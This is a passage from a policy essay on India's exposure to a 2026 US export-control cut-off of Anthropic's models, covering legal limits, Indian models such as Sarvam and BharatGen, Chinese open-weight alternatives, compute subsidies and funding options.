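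This promise gives India weak protection, because Krishnan was describing a conversation and the cut-off was still in force when he spoke. It also covers only technology that India already has. Krishnan said the Americans were considering a way to review models before release, so they could withhold the next one from India without breaking the promise.

The way the June order was issued is another reason for doubt. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). If the department can act alone and overnight, friendly talks with a visiting delegation are unlikely to stop it.

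American law might have offered India more protection. For years the Commerce Department had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export, because the user never receives the software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the technology behind it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later. A victory in court might not have lasted, because Congress is considering a bill that would give the department explicit power over remote access.

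### Why servers in India would not have helped

The American order applied to the models and the people using them, wherever the computers were. In export law, an in-country transfer is the passing of a controlled item from one person to another within the same foreign country. If Fable had been running in Mumbai, Anthropic would still have needed an American licence to let a customer in Pune use it. Anthropic rents its Indian capacity from Amazon, another American company. If an Indian law had ordered both companies to continue, they would have had to disobey either the Indian or the American government.

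Something similar had happened in India in July 2025, when Microsoft stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. Nayara lost access to its email and its own data. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service after about a week. Microsoft had some choice because neither India nor the United States had imposed the sanctions, whereas Anthropic had no choice in June.

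When Amodei talks of partnership, he is describing what Anthropic would like to do, and nothing that happened in June suggests that it wanted to abandon its Indian customers. It publicly objected to the order the day it arrived. But Infosys can negotiate with Anthropic only over things Anthropic controls, such as price and technical support, and Anthropic doesn't control export law. Indian firms can be ordinary commercial partners and still depend on a foreign government.

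Anthropic also had closer ties to the US government after the dispute. It promised American agencies earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. It still wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would make another overnight shutdown less likely, but Indians would have no vote in it if it were American.

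### What the alternatives would protect

Indian companies can reduce this dependence by using models built in India or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The table compares these options with Claude on Indian servers.

| | Claude on servers in India | Downloaded Chinese model | Sarvam's Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the data stay in India? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
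| Does the model run in India? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who owns the model? | Anthropic | Its Chinese developer, though users keep their copies | Sarvam |
| What could a foreign government stop? | All use, overnight | The release of new versions | The sale of new American chips |

### Indian models and American chips

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, is the best-known Indian developer. At the February summit it launched two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, both trained from scratch in India. Sarvam claimed, according to Sify, that the larger model could beat Google's Gemini Flash and China's DeepSeek R1 on several benchmarks, though R1 was already a year old. In June Sarvam raised $300 million, half of it from HCLTech.

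On 22 November Sarvam announced an improved version of its larger model. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests it performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at less than a fifth of the price. Amodei's warning about benchmarks applies to Indian developers too, but the result is plausible for a model of this size.

Flash-Lite is at the cheap, fast end of Google's range, so Sarvam isn't yet competing with Fable or Mythos. But many Indian services need a cheap, fast model. Sarvam charges Rs 25 per million output tokens, so a farming helpline could produce about 40 answers of 1,000 tokens each for one rupee. A model like this may be good enough to explain a crop disease in Kannada, but it is much less likely to find a hidden flaw in a bank's software.

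In July, Sarvam announced plans to build a model with more than a trillion parameters, also from scratch in India, according to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

BharatGen, a government-funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, launched its Param2 model at the February summit. Param2 has 17 billion parameters and works in 22 Indian languages. Public comparisons with foreign models are scarce, so its quality is hard to judge.

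The government has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models, eight of them for small language models. One company it backs, Chariot, launched its first models in late November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

A paper from the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, describes Sarvam's platform as "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India", but Nvidia says that Sarvam trained its models on more than 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The IndiaAI Mission has assembled over 38,000 chips, which Indian teams can rent for about Rs 65 an hour. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that their makers include the American companies Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google.

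Depending on foreign chips is less dangerous than depending on a foreign model. Chips already in India would keep working if the United States banned further sales, so a ban would slow India's next model without stopping the current one. US limits on chip sales are still a real risk. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's purchases of advanced chips, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later.

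India's 38,000 chips could in theory train a frontier model, but they come from different makers and are spread across many companies' data centres. A large training run needs thousands of matching chips wired closely together. Training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 11 weeks if all 38,000 chips were as fast as that estimate assumes and did nothing else.

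The official figures for chip use are inconsistent. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives 9.3 million chip-hours as the total the government had approved by August. But by 8 October the government had committed Rs 1,275 crore in computing subsidies, according to an analysis by the news site ThePrint. That works out to a subsidy of nearly Rs 1,400 an hour for chips that rent for Rs 65 an hour. Even allowing for grants approved between the two dates, the gap suggests that officials may have reported days as hours.

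In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan use ThePrint's analysis to criticise how the government distributes subsidies. Developers of foundation models received about 83 per cent, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8 per cent. They argue that India is backing a few champions without creating the conditions for an industry. They have a point about the researchers, but the developers' share, roughly $110 million, is also small by international standards. One training run at California's threshold costs an estimated $140 million.

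### Open-weight models from China

Kamath asked Amodei whether an Indian entrepreneur should always choose an open-weight model. He mentioned DeepSeek and GLM-5, both Chinese, and thought that building on an open-weight model might help a start-up keep its revenue. Using one would also have protected the start-up in June, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded.

Amodei replied that many Chinese models are "distilled from the big US labs", meaning that their developers train them partly on answers from American models. In the same reply, he criticised their benchmark scores and said buyers care far more about quality than price.

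Later events support Amodei's view when the work is difficult. The Indian government spent months getting Mythos for its security team, CERT-In, even though the IT ministry thought other models could do most of the testing. No large Indian IT company is publicly known to have dropped Claude because of the June order.

His argument is weaker for routine work. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best American ones. That gap is serious for someone looking for unknown software flaws, but it matters much less to a company that sorts customer emails, because models could already do that well a year ago.

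Anthropic's own tests after the Amazon report are also slight evidence against the claim about benchmarks. Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that Fable had found. The test was easy, and Anthropic used the result to argue that Fable had revealed nothing dangerous. But the test involved practical work, not a public benchmark that the Chinese developer could have prepared for.

Indian companies seem to want a choice of models more than they want to leave American ones. In June, HFS Research argued in *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* (2026) that Indian IT firms would need open-source alternatives and systems for switching between models. Infosys already offers its clients something similar. In November, Sarvam added DeepSeek's models to Token Factory, a service that runs several developers' models on chips in India, according to EconoTimes' *India's Sarvam Adds DeepSeek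 Models to Its AI Platform* (2026). Sarvam has its own models and would probably not sell access to a competitor's unless it expected customers to want them. This suggests there is demand for Chinese models in India, but it doesn't show how many customers have switched.

The decision also set off an online backlash, which Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reported on 19 November. Some critics objected that Sarvam had received government help to develop Indian technology. Two days before that report, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned against dependence on foreign models in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

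Sarvam's position is more consistent than it looks. When a Chinese model runs on Indian servers, its developer doesn't receive the customer's data and can't turn the model off. But the model might give China's view of its disputed border with India, or contain undiscovered weaknesses. Indian users would also rely on Chinese companies for new versions.

### Whether to build or to bargain

Raghavan wants India to invest in its own models, computing power and talent. Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) reported his case four days after the June order. His company would benefit from such spending, but his argument is good. People who have trained a large model know how to update it, adapt it to Indian languages and look for problems in foreign models, and they can't learn all of that by downloading someone else's model.

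The obstacle is money. The June order led to proposals for a fund of Rs 50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. That is 50 times the IndiaAI Mission's current annual budget and roughly a fifth of India's total spending on research and development. Yet Anthropic raised about 16 times the proposed annual amount in its November share sale alone. With $5 billion a year, India could probably train very good models, but it would struggle to keep up with the best.

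Nilekani has long argued that India should focus on building applications and leave the largest models to others. He too has a financial interest, since Infosys earns money by fitting other companies' models into its clients' systems.

A broader argument for his position is that full sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries. Even American AI companies get their most advanced chips largely from Taiwan, whose factories need Dutch machines. The United States can accept this dependence because Taiwan and the Netherlands also need things from it. India could seek similar bargaining power by becoming so useful as a market and a source of engineers that any country that cut it off would hurt itself.

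The events of June only modestly support this argument. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and Indian officials got a hearing in Washington within two weeks. But the controls ended after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards and satisfied American officials, and Anthropic's account of the settlement doesn't mention pressure from any foreign government.

India's bargaining power also depends on having alternatives, so it needs some models of its own even if it never builds the best one. Instructions written for Claude might produce mistakes in another model, but a bank that has already tested its loan-checking system on Sarvam's model could switch to it within days. The government could require tested backups for essential services such as payments and hospitals. It has asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to identify gaps in India's AI strategy, according to Free Press Journal's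 *Govt to Double Down on Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

India could also spend more on data in its less common languages. Sahdev (2026) points out in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that computing power gets cheaper without India's help. Nobody abroad has much reason to record conversations in Santali or Bodo, and such recordings would improve both Indian and foreign models.

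With these measures, India could keep ordinary services running through another cut-off, but it would still depend on American models for the hardest work. If Amodei is right about how fast AI is improving, being even a few months behind will become a bigger disadvantage, and so will losing access to the best model.
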